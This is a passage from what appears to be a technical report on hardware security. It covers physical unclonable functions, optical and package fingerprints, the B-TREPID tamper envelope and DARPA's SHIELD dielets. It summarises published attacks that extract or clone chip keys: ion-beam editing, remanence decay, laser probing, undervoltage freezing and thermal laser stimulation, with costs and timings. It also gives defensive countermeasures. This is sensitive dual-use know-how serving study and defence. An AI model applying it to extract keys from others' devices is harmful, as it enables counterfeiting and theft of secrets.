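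A PUF with a single challenge concentrates the risk in one secret. Rührmair and colleagues point out that such a PUF is immune to modeling but not necessarily safer overall, because an attacker who probes the output of the SRAM cells during startup gets everything needed to rebuild the key. A hashed strong PUF takes far more probing to break, because the attacker must either capture enough internal responses to train a model or physically measure the arbiter delays.

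## Testing whether the fingerprint can be read out or copied

Modeling attacks use only a PUF's responses. An attacker with the chip in a laboratory can also examine the silicon, which matters most for a weak PUF because its response never leaves the chip. Researchers have attacked PUFs this way since at least 2013, but they use "cloning" to describe several quite different achievements.

The most basic attack is to learn the PUF's response. For an SRAM PUF, the response and the public helper data are enough to calculate the key. Another device holding that key, such as a laptop, can then sign a verifier's random numbers as well as the chip can, and a remote verifier cannot tell them apart. An attacker therefore rarely needs to reproduce the physical structure itself, with the same tiny mismatch in every pair of transistors, which is what "unclonable" refers to. That would be far harder,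 and none of the attacks below does it.

### A second chip with the same response

If a product's firmware is encrypted with a key from the PUF, a laptop may not be enough, because a counterfeiter may want a chip that produces the right response at power-up and runs the firmware unchanged. In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*, Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) made such a chip by editing a second chip with a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts circuits at microscopic scale. The edited chip's SRAM gave the same response as the original's.

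Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues first worked out the target chip's response and then disconnected selected transistors in a second chip, according to their slides for *Invasive PUF Analysis* (2013). A memory cell missing a transistor on one side always starts with the same value, but the memory could still store data normally.

The copy therefore has the same bits as the original, but each bit comes from a missing transistor instead of a slight mismatch. A verifier who sees only the response, or a key derived from it, can't detect the difference.

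This was a proof of concept, and each copy needs its own edits. If every cell takes one cut, copying the 1,275-cell fingerprint in the earlier key example would take 1,275 cuts per chip. That might be worthwhile for one valuable target, but hardly for a whole shipment of counterfeits.

### Recovering a fingerprint without opening the chip

SRAM keeps its contents briefly after the power goes off. Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann studied two 65-nanometer test chips in *On the Effectiveness of the Remanence Decay Side-Channel to Clone Memory-based PUFs*. Stored data in these chips faded over about two milliseconds, and each cell lost its value at a slightly different time.

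The firmware creates a weakness if it overwrites the fingerprint with a known pattern, such as all ones. After a very brief power cut, some cells return to their fingerprint values while others still hold ones. The device derives a wrong key from this mixture, which affects its answer to a query. By comparing answers after power cuts of different lengths, an attacker can work back from the known pattern to the fingerprint, guessing only a few changed bits at each step.

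The attack requires ordinary laboratory equipment and control of the power supply, and it doesn't damage the chip. For a 128-bit key derived from 128 bytes of SRAM, Oren and colleagues estimated that the search would take about two months on one processor and could be split across several. They based the estimate on the decay they measured, and they don't report completing the search.

Larger fingerprints are harder to recover. A plain search with 2⁶⁴ guesses would recover only about 216 bits, or 315 with more precise control of the decay. However, error correction helps the attacker because many slightly different readings lead to the same key, so the search doesn't have to get every cell right.

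Firmware should still erase the response after use, but overwriting it with random data would probably be safer than using a fixed pattern, which gives the attacker a starting point. Oren and colleagues suggest reserving a block of memory for the PUF or waiting for old data to fade before reading the fingerprint. They consider both impractical for cheap radio tags and medical implants. A large processor can easily spare a few milliseconds at startup, but the wait must be long enough for cold memory, which keeps its data longer.

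The fading times could also help a verifier. They were almost completely uncorrelated between corresponding cells on the two chips, so the order in which cells lose their data is also a fingerprint. A copy that reproduces only the startup values would probably fail a check of that order. It is too early to rely on such a check, because the researchers had not yet tested how temperature and aging affect it.

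### Looking through the back of the die

Layers of metal wiring cover the front of a modern chip, but the silicon at the back is transparent to near-infrared light. Laboratories that investigate faulty chips therefore examine the transistors from the back, and attackers can use the same equipment.

Transistors emit a few photons when they switch. In *Physical Characterization of Arbiter PUFs* (2014), Tajik, Dietz and colleagues used these photons to time the signals in an eight-stage arbiter PUF on a programmable chip made with a 180-nanometer process. They opened the chip, thinned its back, and repeated each measurement 50 million times, which gave a precision of about 6 picoseconds with equipment that cost about €30,000. From the delays of individual stages, they predicted a gap of 195 picoseconds between the two paths for a new challenge, and measured 199.

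This attack doesn't need any responses. The team calculated that characterizing a 64-stage arbiter PUF would take 65 challenges, compared with 2,555 challenge-response pairs for a 99% accurate model. Combining arbiters with XOR makes modeling much harder but gives little protection against this attack, because the attacker times each arbiter separately, so nine arbiters would take nine times as many measurements.

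But the attacker must have the chip and repeat each challenge more than a million times. The test circuit also had no arbiter, so the team inferred the responses from the delays. Newer chips run at lower voltages, so they emit less light. On the tested chip, reducing the supply from 2.2 to 1.8 volts would cut the number of photons to a third.

Laser probing works better on small transistors. The voltage in a transistor slightly changes how much laser light it reflects, so a laser can reveal what a circuit is doing without touching it. In *No Place to Hide* (2016), Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues used this method on a 60-nanometer FPGA with a key generator of their own design, in which a PUF-derived key unlocked an encrypted key. Images of the registers, the small circuits that hold data during a calculation, revealed the PUF key, the encrypted key and the unlocked key. They also measured a ring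 oscillator's frequency, which could let an attacker predict the results of comparisons between rings.

Each key had only eight bits, and the researchers had chosen the values and placed the circuits themselves. A real attacker would have to find the registers, perhaps by studying the same design on another FPGA, and then make the chip repeat its startup many times. The experiment shows that an attacker can see a response that never leaves the chip, but it is weaker evidence that someone could take a full key from a commercial product.

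### Does opening the chip destroy the fingerprint?

Sellers of PUFs often claim that tampering changes the response and so destroys the key. *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, a 2014 review by Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues, describes this property as "generally assumed and seldom verified". It reports that an attacker can remove up to 99% of a chip's thickness without changing its SRAM response. The transistors occupy a thin layer at the front, and most of the silicon behind them only provides mechanical support.

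Ring oscillators also survive the opening and thinning of a chip, with a negligible effect on their frequencies, according to fault-analysis studies that Lohrke and colleagues cite in their 2016 paper. They knew of experiments confirming tamper evidence against fully invasive attacks only for optical PUFs and for coating PUFs, which measure a protective layer over the chip.

Error correction can hide whatever damage does occur. The example code from earlier almost always recovers the key when 12% of the cells (about 153 of 1,275) are wrong, whether heat or a polishing machine caused the errors. According to the 2014 review, the more stable a manufacturer makes a fingerprint, the less sensitive it becomes to tampering.

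A laser disturbs a ring while pointed at it. When Lohrke and colleagues increased the laser power, the ring's frequency shifted by 0.15%. The laser's total effect was probably larger, since this figure is only the difference between two power settings. Rings of one type on another FPGA differed by about 1%, so an attacker who treated them unevenly might get some comparisons wrong. Probing every ring the same way avoids most of this problem. The shift disappears when the laser is off, so the chip can detect it only by checking its rings during the attack.

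If a vendor claims that a chip's fingerprint reveals tampering, a buyer can ask for a test in which a laboratory enrolls several chips, opens and thins them from the back, and measures them again. If the responses change no more than they do with ordinary changes in temperature, a matching fingerprint is poor evidence that nobody has opened the chip. Enclosures that sense tampering are a separate form of protection, so their test results don't show that a bare SRAM PUF can detect it too.

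### Freezing a chip while it holds a key

Many secure chips erase sensitive data when their sensors detect a stopped clock or an abnormal voltage. *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this defense. If the supply voltage falls quickly enough to a certain level, the clock and logic stop but the memory keeps its contents. The sensors may detect the drop, but the circuits that should erase the data no longer work, so the attacker has as long as necessary to read it.

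The researchers demonstrated this on 28-nanometer FPGAs from AMD and Microchip. They also bypassed the alarm system of an FPGA version of the OpenTitan security chip. They used a laser to tell whether a register in a frozen AMD chip held a 0 or a 1. They then used radio-frequency measurements of the power wiring to recover one byte of an encryption key that the circuit had split into three random-looking parts as a defense. This second method required 20,000 practice measurements.

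Laser equipment of this kind rents for a few hundred dollars an hour. An earlier version of *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2025) gave a scan time of about 35 minutes for a single register bit. Reading a 256-bit key one bit at a time would therefore take about 149 hours and cost roughly $45,000 at $300 an hour. Scanning several bits at once would cost less.

None of these experiments read a PUF response, but they matter for PUFs because a key in a register looks the same whether it came from a fuse or a fingerprint. The PUF protects the key while the chip is off, but not after the chip has rebuilt it.

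Microchip's security advisory *PSIRT-118* (2025) describes the attack as extremely unlikely to expose the keys that the company's chips derive from a PUF to load a new design, because loading is infrequent and usually takes place somewhere trusted. This reasoning is reasonable for those keys, but it wouldn't apply to a device that rebuilds an identity key at every startup, because an attacker who has the device can restart it and try again.

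The raw fingerprint may be harder to protect than the key because the proposed fix erases registers through reset inputs that work without a clock, and ordinary SRAM cells have no such input. In earlier experiments, researchers lowered the voltage of a secure smartcard chip until its clock stopped. Its SRAM kept its data and still responded to a laser, though the researchers didn't extract the data.

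It is still uncertain how well the attack works on chips whose circuits are fixed at the factory. Mitard and colleagues bypassed some sensors that were fixed circuits, but they note that FPGAs may be more vulnerable because of their larger electrical capacitance. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* states that the attack can generally apply to any chip that can't erase its secrets effectively when the voltage drops. In December 2025, AMD was still investigating a dozen of its other product lines.

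### Stored keys under the same equipment

Stored keys can also be read out, so these results would be a poor argument for going back to them. In *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (2018), Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues read a complete 256-bit key from a 20-nanometer Xilinx FPGA that was switched off. The key was in a small battery-powered SRAM. Warming each cell with a laser slightly changed the current from the battery, and the change depended on the stored bit. The back of the die was already exposed, so the team didn't have to open the package.

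Developing the attack took less than seven hours, which would cost about $2,100 in rented laboratory time. Each further key would cost about $75. Because the chip was off, none of its defenses could respond.

The same method might read an SRAM PUF, but the chip would have to be on, and the attacker would have to stop it before it erased the response. Other circuits would also add noise to the current. The battery-backed cells were unusually large, about 3 micrometers across, while ordinary SRAM cells in a 20-nanometer process are roughly 0.3 micrometers across. The team expected even a recent high-resolution lens to resolve only about 0.47 micrometers, so the method probably couldn't distinguish individual SRAM PUF cells on a 20-nanometer chip.

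It is less clear whether anyone had already read an SRAM PUF this way on an older chip. The 2014 review by Helfmeier and colleagues includes a laser image of the SRAM in a 180-nanometer microcontroller and says the full response can be recovered from the image. The 2018 paper, which shares three authors with the review, says earlier experiments of this kind had detected changes in the data without extracting it.

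| | Fused key | Battery-backed key | Key from an SRAM PUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What remains when the chip is off | The key | The key | Transistor differences and public helper data |
| Can the chip erase it after an alarm? | Not normally | Yes, if the chip is on | It can erase the key and response, but not the transistor differences |
| Published evidence of an attack | Readout with an electron microscope, cited by Lohrke and colleagues | A full 256-bit key from a 20-nanometer FPGA | An edited chip with the same response, and an estimated two processor-months for recovery through fading data |

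A PUF's main advantage is that an attacker usually has to run the chip to read its fingerprint, which gives the chip's defenses a chance to respond. The fingerprint's permanence is a disadvantage. A chip can erase its helper data after an alarm, but an attacker who saved a copy can restore it. A battery-backed key, by contrast, is gone once the chip erases it.

### Aging a fingerprint on purpose

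An attacker who controls what the memory holds can degrade an SRAM fingerprint, perhaps until a genuine chip fails its checks. Making one chip imitate another would be much harder. Two unrelated chips differ in about half their bits, so the attacker would have to change the preferred startup value of about 640 of the 1,275 cells in the earlier example without changing the others. The error-correcting code could tolerate about 150 errors, but that still leaves about 490 cells to change, or 38% of the total. In the accelerated tests by Masoumian and colleagues, the equivalent of half a year of aging left the error rate below 13%. More extreme conditions would work faster, but they might also damage the chip. The attacker would also have to know the target chip's response.

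Deliberate aging is therefore a more plausible way to disable an identity than to copy one. The chip should keep other software out of the PUF's memory, as with anti-aging writes. Aging can also expose stored data. Mitard and colleagues mention attacks that recover old data from the wear it leaves in transistors, so a key kept in the same cells for years might leave a trace even after the chip erases it.

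### What the defenses cost

The fix for Chypnosis stores each sensitive bit in a pair of registers, one that resets to 0 and another that resets to 1. One register, chosen at random, holds the bit and the other holds its opposite, so the reset doesn't reveal the data. In the researchers' tests, the fix stopped the attack on both makers' FPGAs. On a small encryption circuit, it increased power consumption by 23%, nearly tripled the number of lookup tables and reduced the maximum clock speed by 23%. The relative overhead would be much lower on a large chip with only a few registers to protect. AMD and Microchip both recommend a clock monitor with this kind of reset, although AMD says it hasn't confirmed that this works.

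A designer can defend against laser probing by randomizing the registers' starting values or scattering the key bits in an unpredictable order. Ordinary light sensors are unlikely to help because the laser's wavelength is too long to trigger them. Rings spread across the chip could detect local heating from the laser, but only while the chip is on.

For battery-backed memory, Lohrke and colleagues added electrical noise to the supply current, which made the key unreadable in their test. They calculated that the battery would still last 11 years, but this excludes the power used by the noise source, which they could not estimate.

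Manufacturers don't promise to stop every such attack. In *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (September 2026), which is about another laser attack, AMD says that its 7-Series FPGAs were not designed to keep designs secret from someone who physically has the device. AMD advises customers at higher risk to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures, and coatings that make the die harder to reach. Anyone checking the identity of an exposed chip should therefore consider who has had it, for how long, and with what equipment.

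### Breaking one chip or many

Each fingerprint is different, so reading one doesn't reveal the others, but an attacker can reuse the method. At Lohrke and colleagues' prices, reading the battery-backed keys of 1,000 FPGAs would cost about $77,000 and take about 250 hours of laboratory time after the initial development. The attacker would also need access to all 1,000 chips.

A counterfeiter may need to extract only one signing key, because any number of fake devices can use it along with the genuine chip's certificate. A verifier who checks only the signature and certificate would accept them all. A central record would show the same identity turning up in several places, but couldn't show which device was genuine. Editing chips with an ion beam doesn't scale this way, because every copy takes the same work.

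Secrets that many chips share are the most dangerous to lose. Xilinx gave all its Ultrascale FPGAs the same built-in key, which customers could use to encrypt their own keys before loading them. Anyone who extracted the built-in key could decrypt a customer's encrypted key read from any chip in the family. Even without extracting it, an attacker could copy a customer's encrypted key and design to another board, where the chip could decrypt them because it has the same built-in key. A separate PUF-derived key in each chip would prevent this copying unless the attacker also extracted or reproduced the original chip's fingerprint.

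## Reading optical and material fingerprints from outside the chip

An inspector must mount and power a loose chip to read its SRAM or ring-oscillator fingerprint, and the chip's firmware or circuits must support the reading. Optical and material fingerprints avoid both requirements because they come from a token, a mark or the package surface. They therefore work on dead chips and on designs too old to change.

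### Laser light through a disordered token

In 2002, Pappu and colleagues at MIT described a physical one-way function made from a small block of clear epoxy containing glass spheres at least half a millimeter across. Each block, or token, is worth about one cent, according to *Synthesis of a Semiconducting 2D Material for Novel Strong PUFs* (2023). A laser shines through the block, and a camera on the far side records a grainy pattern of bright and dark spots called speckle.

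Light reaches each point on the camera after bouncing among the spheres along many different routes. A point is bright if the waves arrive in step and dark if they cancel out. The laser's wavelength is only 0.63 micrometers, and changing the length of some routes by much less than that can turn a bright spot dark. A forger would therefore have to position the spheres in three dimensions with sub-micrometer accuracy. According to MIT News, the spheres' locations contain around a trillion bits of information.

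The challenge is the position and angle of the beam. Moving the beam by 60 micrometers or turning the token by a tenth of a degree produced an unrelated pattern, which gives one token about 24 billion usable challenges. Recording them all at one reading per second would take 750 years, so the token is a strong PUF.

The MIT team filtered each image into 2,400 bits and tested four tokens at 144 angles each. Unrelated responses differed in 50% of their bits on average. After routine handling, a token read at the same angle differed from its own record in 25% of bits, compared with about 4% to 8% for the SRAM that Zeinzinger and colleagues tested. A bell-curve fit implies that, with a limit of 41% differing bits, the system would reject a genuine token about 1% of the time and accept a wrong one about 0.3% of the time. Reading several angles would reduce both rates if the errors were independent,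 but a scratch or a badly seated token would probably disturb several angles at once.

Drilling a hole half a millimeter wide and one millimeter deep changed 46% of the bits, enough for the system to reject the token. The limit on changed bits must allow for ordinary handling, so a token with slighter damage might pass.

### Simpler readers, and a design that attackers can model

The original reader needed a mount that returned the token to the same position within a micrometer. Later researchers have tried to make reading easier. *Authentication of optical physical unclonable functions based on single-pixel detection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes replacing the camera with a single light detector and recording how the brightness changes from one challenge to the next. It reports that longer keys and a cleaner signal can lower the false-accept rate to about 10⁻²⁸. That rate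 is too low to observe in trials, so it depends on the statistical model holding far beyond the measured data.

Lio, Bruno and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Robust Speckle Pattern Authentication by Scale Invariant Feature Transform algorithm*, kept the camera but changed how they compared the images. Their software finds distinctive points in each speckle pattern and describes them so that they can still be matched after the image is rotated, zoomed or cropped. They recorded one token's responses to 200 challenges and compared each image with itself and all the others, making 40,000 comparisons. Different responses shared fewer than five points, while an image compared with itself shared more than 400.

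That second figure is a best case, because an image compared with itself has no measurement noise. The method can compensate for a camera that is tilted or too close, but not for a beam that hits the wrong part of the token, because that changes the speckle pattern.

Another approach removes the moving parts. A fixed laser shines through a grid of k pixels, each of which can be open or closed, and a sensor sits behind the scattering material. This gives 2ᵏ challenges in a compact device, but it makes the responses much easier to predict. Light waves add together, so the wave at one point on the sensor is

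E = c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + cₖtₖ

where cᵢ is 1 if pixel i is open and 0 if it is closed, and tᵢ is a complex number fixed by the material. The sensor measures the brightness, |E|², which has one coefficient for each pixel and one for each pair of pixels, or k(k + 1)/2 in total. With 64 pixels there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ challenges, but 2,080 coefficients determine the brightness at that point for all of them. This is the same weakness as in the arbiter PUF.

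Lachner (2023), in *Linear and non-linear machine learning attacks on physical unclonable functions*, reports that this device's own designers predicted its raw speckle images with very high accuracy. His models also succeeded on data from a real device. He knew of no successful learning attack on the original MIT design, probably because each new beam position or angle depends on coefficients that earlier readings reveal little about. But he also says there is little research on attacking optical PUFs.

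### The texture of an ordinary package

A token has to be attached to the chip, but a molded chip package already has a rough surface. The survey *SoK* (2024) describes similar systems that recognize a sheet of paper by microscopic irregularities in its texture. *COUNTERFOIL* (Dhanuskodi, Li and Holcomb, 2020) uses inexpensive cameras to enroll and check chip packages by their surface texture. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2024) also propose using the package's microscopic structure, partly because electronic PUFs need a working chip and are sensitive to their environment.

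Packages from the same mold share some of its texture, much as ring oscillators with the same layout share a bias, so only the differences between moldings can identify a single package. Dhanuskodi and colleagues report that a counterfeiter who stole the same mold would still have limited success in copying an enrolled package, which suggests that those differences are large enough to be useful.

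Wear mostly causes false alarms. Scratches, a protective coating or leftover thermal paste can make a genuine package fail its check. This sensitivity also helps detect remarking, because a counterfeiter who sands off the old part number removes the enrolled texture too. A recycled chip in its original package can still pass the check, as it would with a silicon fingerprint.

### Particles and DNA added to the surface

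A maker can add a clearer pattern to a product. *Unclonable anti-counterfeiting labels based on microlens arrays and luminescent microparticles* (2021) describes a label with randomly placed glowing particles. The maker stores the pattern in a database under a printed serial number, so a reader compares the label with only one record. The researchers emphasize the simple reading hardware, which could let ordinary customers check a product.

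In *Authentication through residual attention-based processing of tampered optical responses* (2024), Wilson, Chen and colleagues at Purdue University let a drop of liquid containing 75-nanometer gold particles dry on silicon and photographed the result at 1,500 times magnification. Software then measured the distances between the particles. Rotating or shifting the image doesn't change those distances, so the microscope doesn't have to be aligned exactly as it was at enrollment.

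The harder problem was telling deliberate tampering from ordinary wear. The team trained a neural network on the 56 largest particle patterns in each image, and it was correct 97.6% of the time. The best conventional method, which averages the distance from each particle to its nearest match, was correct 91.2% of the time. Two others scored below 60%.

All the wear and tampering in this test was simulated, and the researchers did not heat, scratch or reopen any real chip packages. They trained the image-processing software on 40 real images, then generated artificial particle patterns. They moved the particles at random to imitate wear. To imitate tampering, they also tore the pattern apart and filled the gap with new particles. The 97.6% is the network's highest validation accuracy at detecting tampering, and it does not measure how reliably the network tells one chip from another.

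An error rate of 2.4% could be a problem in a large shipment. Suppose 100 chips out of 10,000 have been tampered with. If the network misclassifies tampered and intact chips at the same rate, it will flag about 98 of the tampered chips, but also about 238 intact ones.

Real wear could be worse than the simulated wear. Physics World's *AI-assisted photonic detector identifies fake semiconductor chips* notes that high temperatures can degrade such patterns and that patterns printed on a package can rub off. Embedding the particles would protect them, but a microscope would still need a clear view through the packaging.

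DNA marking identifies who applied the mark rather than the individual chip, because the same DNA goes on many parts. In late 2012, the US Defense Logistics Agency began requiring suppliers to mark certain microcircuits with ink containing plant-derived DNA. An inspector can check for the ink's fluorescence with a special light, but confirming the DNA sequence requires a swab and a laboratory test. If a distributor unknowingly buys counterfeits and marks them, those parts carry the same evidence of origin as genuine ones.

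### Moving a mark to another chip

A surface mark identifies only the surface that carries it, so a counterfeiter may be able to pass off a fake chip by sticking on a genuine label peeled from a scrapped one. Some labels use fragile material meant to tear when removed, but MIT News' *This tiny, tamper-proof ID tag can authenticate almost anything* points out that a solvent could dissolve the glue and free the label intact.

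*A Packageless Anti-Tampering Tag Utilizing Unclonable Sub-THz Wave Scattering* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tag whose fingerprint comes from metal particles in the glue beneath it. The tag is a chip of about 4 square millimeters, and the particles are roughly 0.3 millimeters across. The reader sends radio waves at about 263 GHz, a frequency high enough to be sensitive to the particles. The tag directs the waves down through its silicon, collects what the particles scatter back, and returns the signal to the reader. It repeats this for 16 combinations of transmitting and receiving slots. Peeling off the tag should disturb the particles and change the response.

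The researchers trained a neural network on 820 pairs of readings and tested it on 153. It made one mistake, for an accuracy of 99.34%. With so few test pairs, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3% or 4%.

The experiment also didn't test the attack that the tag is meant to stop, in which someone removes the tag from one product and sticks it on another. Instead, the researchers applied glue to a set of 3D-printed holders and pressed each one against the same chip, which showed that the chip could tell different glue patterns apart. They also powered the chip's clock externally in the fingerprint tests, although the finished tag should run on light.

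The reader has to be within about 4 centimeters of the tag and tilted by less than 10 degrees, which would suit an inspection bench. Ruonan Han, one of the researchers, told MIT News that nobody can reproduce the fingerprint once a counterfeiter has broken the layer of glue. But a counterfeiter could try to cut away the top of the package with the tag still attached, without breaking the glue, and bond that piece to another chip.

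A counterfeiter could also leave the marked surface in place, grind into the package from below and replace the die. This would take skill and time, so it is more plausible for an expensive processor than for a cheap component. A mark that crosses a seam would help if the counterfeiter had to break that seam to open the package. But reading the top surface alone cannot show that the original die is still underneath.

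### A cover that produces the key

One way around this problem is to put the reader inside. In 2018, a German research team introduced the B-TREPID envelope, a foil that wraps around an entire circuit board. Two of its layers contain a mesh of electrodes, and two more shield the mesh from outside interference. A circuit inside the envelope measures the electrical coupling, or capacitance, between electrodes, which varies with small manufacturing differences. The device combines these measurements with helper data to rebuild its key.

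Older security enclosures use a battery to power sensors throughout the product's life. If a sensor detects an intrusion, the device erases its key from memory. B-TREPID needs no battery because it holds no key while the power is off. If someone drills through the foil during that time, some capacitances change, and the device should fail to rebuild its key at the next startup. While the device is running, a separate circuit continuously checks for tampering.

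Maringer and Hiller (2025) report in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* that a drill wider than 0.3 millimeters destroys one electrode in each layer. This removes 23 of the foil's 128 capacitance values, or 18%. That is the number expected from an 8 by 16 grid, where one row and one column together contain 8 + 16 − 1 = 23 values.

Noise, aging, temperature and humidity also affect the foil, so it needs error correction. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) gives a formal definition of tamper evidence, which requires that altering the object very probably changes its response to at least one challenge. If a cover produces a key, a change in its response reveals tampering only when it is too large for the error-correction decoder to repair.

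### Why error correction helps the driller

Suppose an attacker drills into a B-TREPID envelope while the device is off, then turns it on and taps the wire that carries the measurements. The drilling destroys 23 cells of the foil, so if each cell gives three bits, the attacker is missing 69 bits. But the attacker also has the public helper data and knows the error-correcting code.

The attacker can work out from the layout which cells are missing, so their values are easier to repair than errors in unknown places. A code that can always correct t wrong cells can also fill in 2t missing ones, so the attacker has to guess at most 23 − 2t cells.

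| Wrong cells the code can correct | Missing cells it can fill in | Cells left to guess | Bits left to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 23 | 69 |
| 3 | 6 | 17 | 51 |
| 7 | 14 | 9 | 27 |
| 11 | 22 | 1 | 3 |

If each cell independently gave a wrong value in 0.5% of readings, the code would have to correct seven wrong cells to keep startup failures below one in a million. That would leave the attacker at most 27 bits to guess, or about 134 million possibilities, which a computer could try within minutes. This estimate holds if the attacker reads the other 105 cells correctly, which would happen about 59% of the time at this error rate.

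A designer can reduce this problem with a wiretap code, which mixes the secret with random bits so that someone who is missing enough cells learns almost nothing about it. But the code can't make up for having too few cells. A 2022 design for the 128-cell foil had a claimed security of 100 bits, but Maringer and Hiller point out that the destroyed cells contain only 69 bits. They also prove that 100 bits would require at least 389 cells unless the helper data leaked information about the secret.

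They also calculated how many cells 128-bit security would take, with at most one startup failure in a million. The lower limits in the table are for three bits per cell. The last column gives a number of cells that is enough with a suitable code and two bits per cell, the most economical choice they could guarantee.

| Share of cells the drill destroys | Cells needed at the very least | Cells known to be enough |
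|---|---|---|
| 10% | 850 | 2,664 |
| 18% | 459 | 1,399 |

Wrapping the board in a larger foil with the same electrode spacing wouldn't solve the problem. On a grid of 32 by 44 cells, a drill that broke one electrode in each layer would destroy only 75 of 1,408 cells, or about 5%. Keeping the loss at 18% would require electrodes so close together that the same drill broke three or four in each layer. Maringer and Hiller consider such a reduction in size feasible.

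Reading more bits from each cell can weaken security. A well-equipped attacker might drill extra holes, connect to the analog wiring, and repeat the measurements until the noise averages out. Maringer and Hiller assumed that this would destroy 36% of the cells. With four possible values per cell, about 1,400 cells would still be enough to guarantee security. With 32 equally likely values, they could not guarantee it even with 20,000 cells. The device's own readings are noisy at that resolution, so it needs strong error correction, and an attacker with much cleaner measurements can use that correction too.

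These figures include random measurement noise but assume that the cells are independent and that the circuit has already compensated for temperature and humidity. A foil that aged unevenly, or whose neighboring cells varied together, would need more cells, so its designers would have to measure both effects on finished covers. The foil also has to let heat out, which would be particularly difficult around an AI accelerator.

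## Embedding an authentication chip: DARPA's SHIELD program

The B-TREPID foil protects a whole circuit board, but DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted something small and cheap enough for every component on it. In 2014 it announced Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD), a program to develop a tiny radio chip, or dielet, that manufacturers would seal into the package of each genuine part. Two teams built dielets, and one showed that a reader could authenticate a dielet inside a packaged chip within seconds. Showing that the chip beside the dielet is genuine is harder, because only the package holds the two together.

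### What DARPA asked for

Paperwork is a weak safeguard when a part has many owners. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman) cites a Joint Strike Fighter component that changes hands 15 times before final installation. SHIELD aimed to let any of those owners check the part itself.

DARPA specified a dielet 100 micrometers square that would cost less than a cent and contain a full encryption engine and tamper sensors. The program also aimed for up to 100,000 transistors and power consumption below 50 microwatts, according to DARPA's *Teeny Tiny Guardians of Our Chips* (2015). A handheld probe would supply the power by radio.

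The dielet would have no electrical connection to its host, so chipmakers wouldn't have to change their designs. They could also attach dielets to finished parts they already trusted, and an inspector could check a part without switching it on. But without a connection, the dielet couldn't read a serial number from the host, test the host, or directly detect that someone had replaced it.

### One check, step by step

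The 2014 announcement and later descriptions of the program give the following sequence:

1. The inspector holds the probe over the dielet. Scientific American's *The Pentagon’s Seek-and-Destroy Mission for Counterfeit Electronics* gives a planned range of half a millimeter. The probe's radio signal powers the dielet.
2. The dielet sends its serial number, which a phone or tablet passes to a central server.
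3. The server looks up the number and sends back a challenge.
4. The dielet encrypts the challenge with its secret key and returns the result, along with a report from its sensors.
5. The server has a copy of the key, so it can calculate the correct answer and compare. It also checks the sensor report and its record of the part.

If the dielet doesn't respond, or its data conflicts with the record, the inspector sets the part aside for closer examination.

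SRI International, a research institute that led one of the two teams, reported that the whole exchange took one to two seconds, including internet delays. At that speed, 10,000 parts would take about three to six hours, plus the time to position the probe over each one. DARPA expected large buyers to use automated probes.

SRI's dielet used AES, a standard cipher in which both sides need the same secret key. The server must therefore protect a copy of every dielet's key, whereas a verifier using the certificates described earlier needs only public keys. SRI stored its copies in Amazon's key management service, and its readers connected to the server through an encrypted link. The 256-bit keys for 3.5 million dielets would fill only 112 megabytes, and anyone who stole them could imitate all of those dielets.

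The server also has to remain available for as long as buyers want to check parts. Serge Leef, who later managed SHIELD, said one possible user was a new Defense Department platform that he expected to run for decades (AFCEA, *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, apparently 2019). If the server shut down and nobody took over its keys, buyers could no longer use the dielets to authenticate parts.

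### Two dielets

The defense contractor Northrop Grumman led the other team, whose design appears in *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) Using Small “Dielets”*. SRI's design appears in its presentation with Bernstein, SHIELD's first program manager, and in a poster by Kane, Braun and colleagues, *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD)*.

| Feature | Program's aim | Northrop Grumman | SRI |
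|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each side | 100 micrometers | 100 micrometers | 100 micrometers |
| Thickness | About 10 micrometers | 20 micrometers | 30 micrometers |
| Manufacturing process | – | 14 nanometers | 28 nanometers |
| Tamper sensors | Heat, light and other signs of tampering | A heat sensor, still in development in 2016 | None described |

Ordinary radio tags connect to a separate antenna that is much larger than the chip. SRI put two antennas on the dielet itself, which made it easier to embed.

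The factory wrote a 256-bit key and a 64-bit identity number into each SRI dielet before cutting up the wafer, and enrolled both with the server. The poster lists the key under "unclonability", but it was fused into the chip rather than derived from the chip's physical variations. Leef, however, told AFCEA that each dielet got its identity from a PUF. He may have meant Northrop Grumman's design, although that team also planned to include write-once memory programmed at the factory.

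For its demonstration, SRI placed a dielet in a small well in a Kyocera package that also held a Xilinx FPGA. The poster shows the signal and the tablet screen from a successful check, which is good evidence that the radio link, encryption and server worked together. But neither the poster nor the presentation reports how many dielets SRI inserted, how many still worked afterward, or how often a genuine one failed. Neither describes any tests of tamper sensors.

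The program had planned to answer some of these questions. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) lists stress tests to show that a dielet doesn't harm its host, and trials with readers at several points in a supply chain. RFID Journal's *DOD Sees Tiny RFID Chip as a Way to Verify Electronics* (2016) reports that Northrop Grumman planned to mix counterfeits into realistic shipments to see whether inspectors would catch them. Those trials would have produced the most useful results for a buyer, but Leef's later account gives no detection rate.

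### The one-cent target

The low cost depended on how many dielets fit on a wafer. RFID Journal estimated 3.5 million for a standard 300-millimeter wafer. The wafer's area equals that of about twice as many 100-micrometer squares, so the estimate probably allows for the gaps needed to cut the dielets apart.

At one cent each, those dielets would bring in $35,000, which would have to cover making, testing and cutting the wafer and writing 3.5 million keys. If half the dielets didn't work, the same work would bring in only $17,500. Testing and programming also have to be extremely fast, since spending one second on each dielet in turn would take about 40 days.

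Such small pieces were hard to handle. In 2015 DARPA showed dummy dielets that researchers had made just to practice cutting, sorting and placing them.

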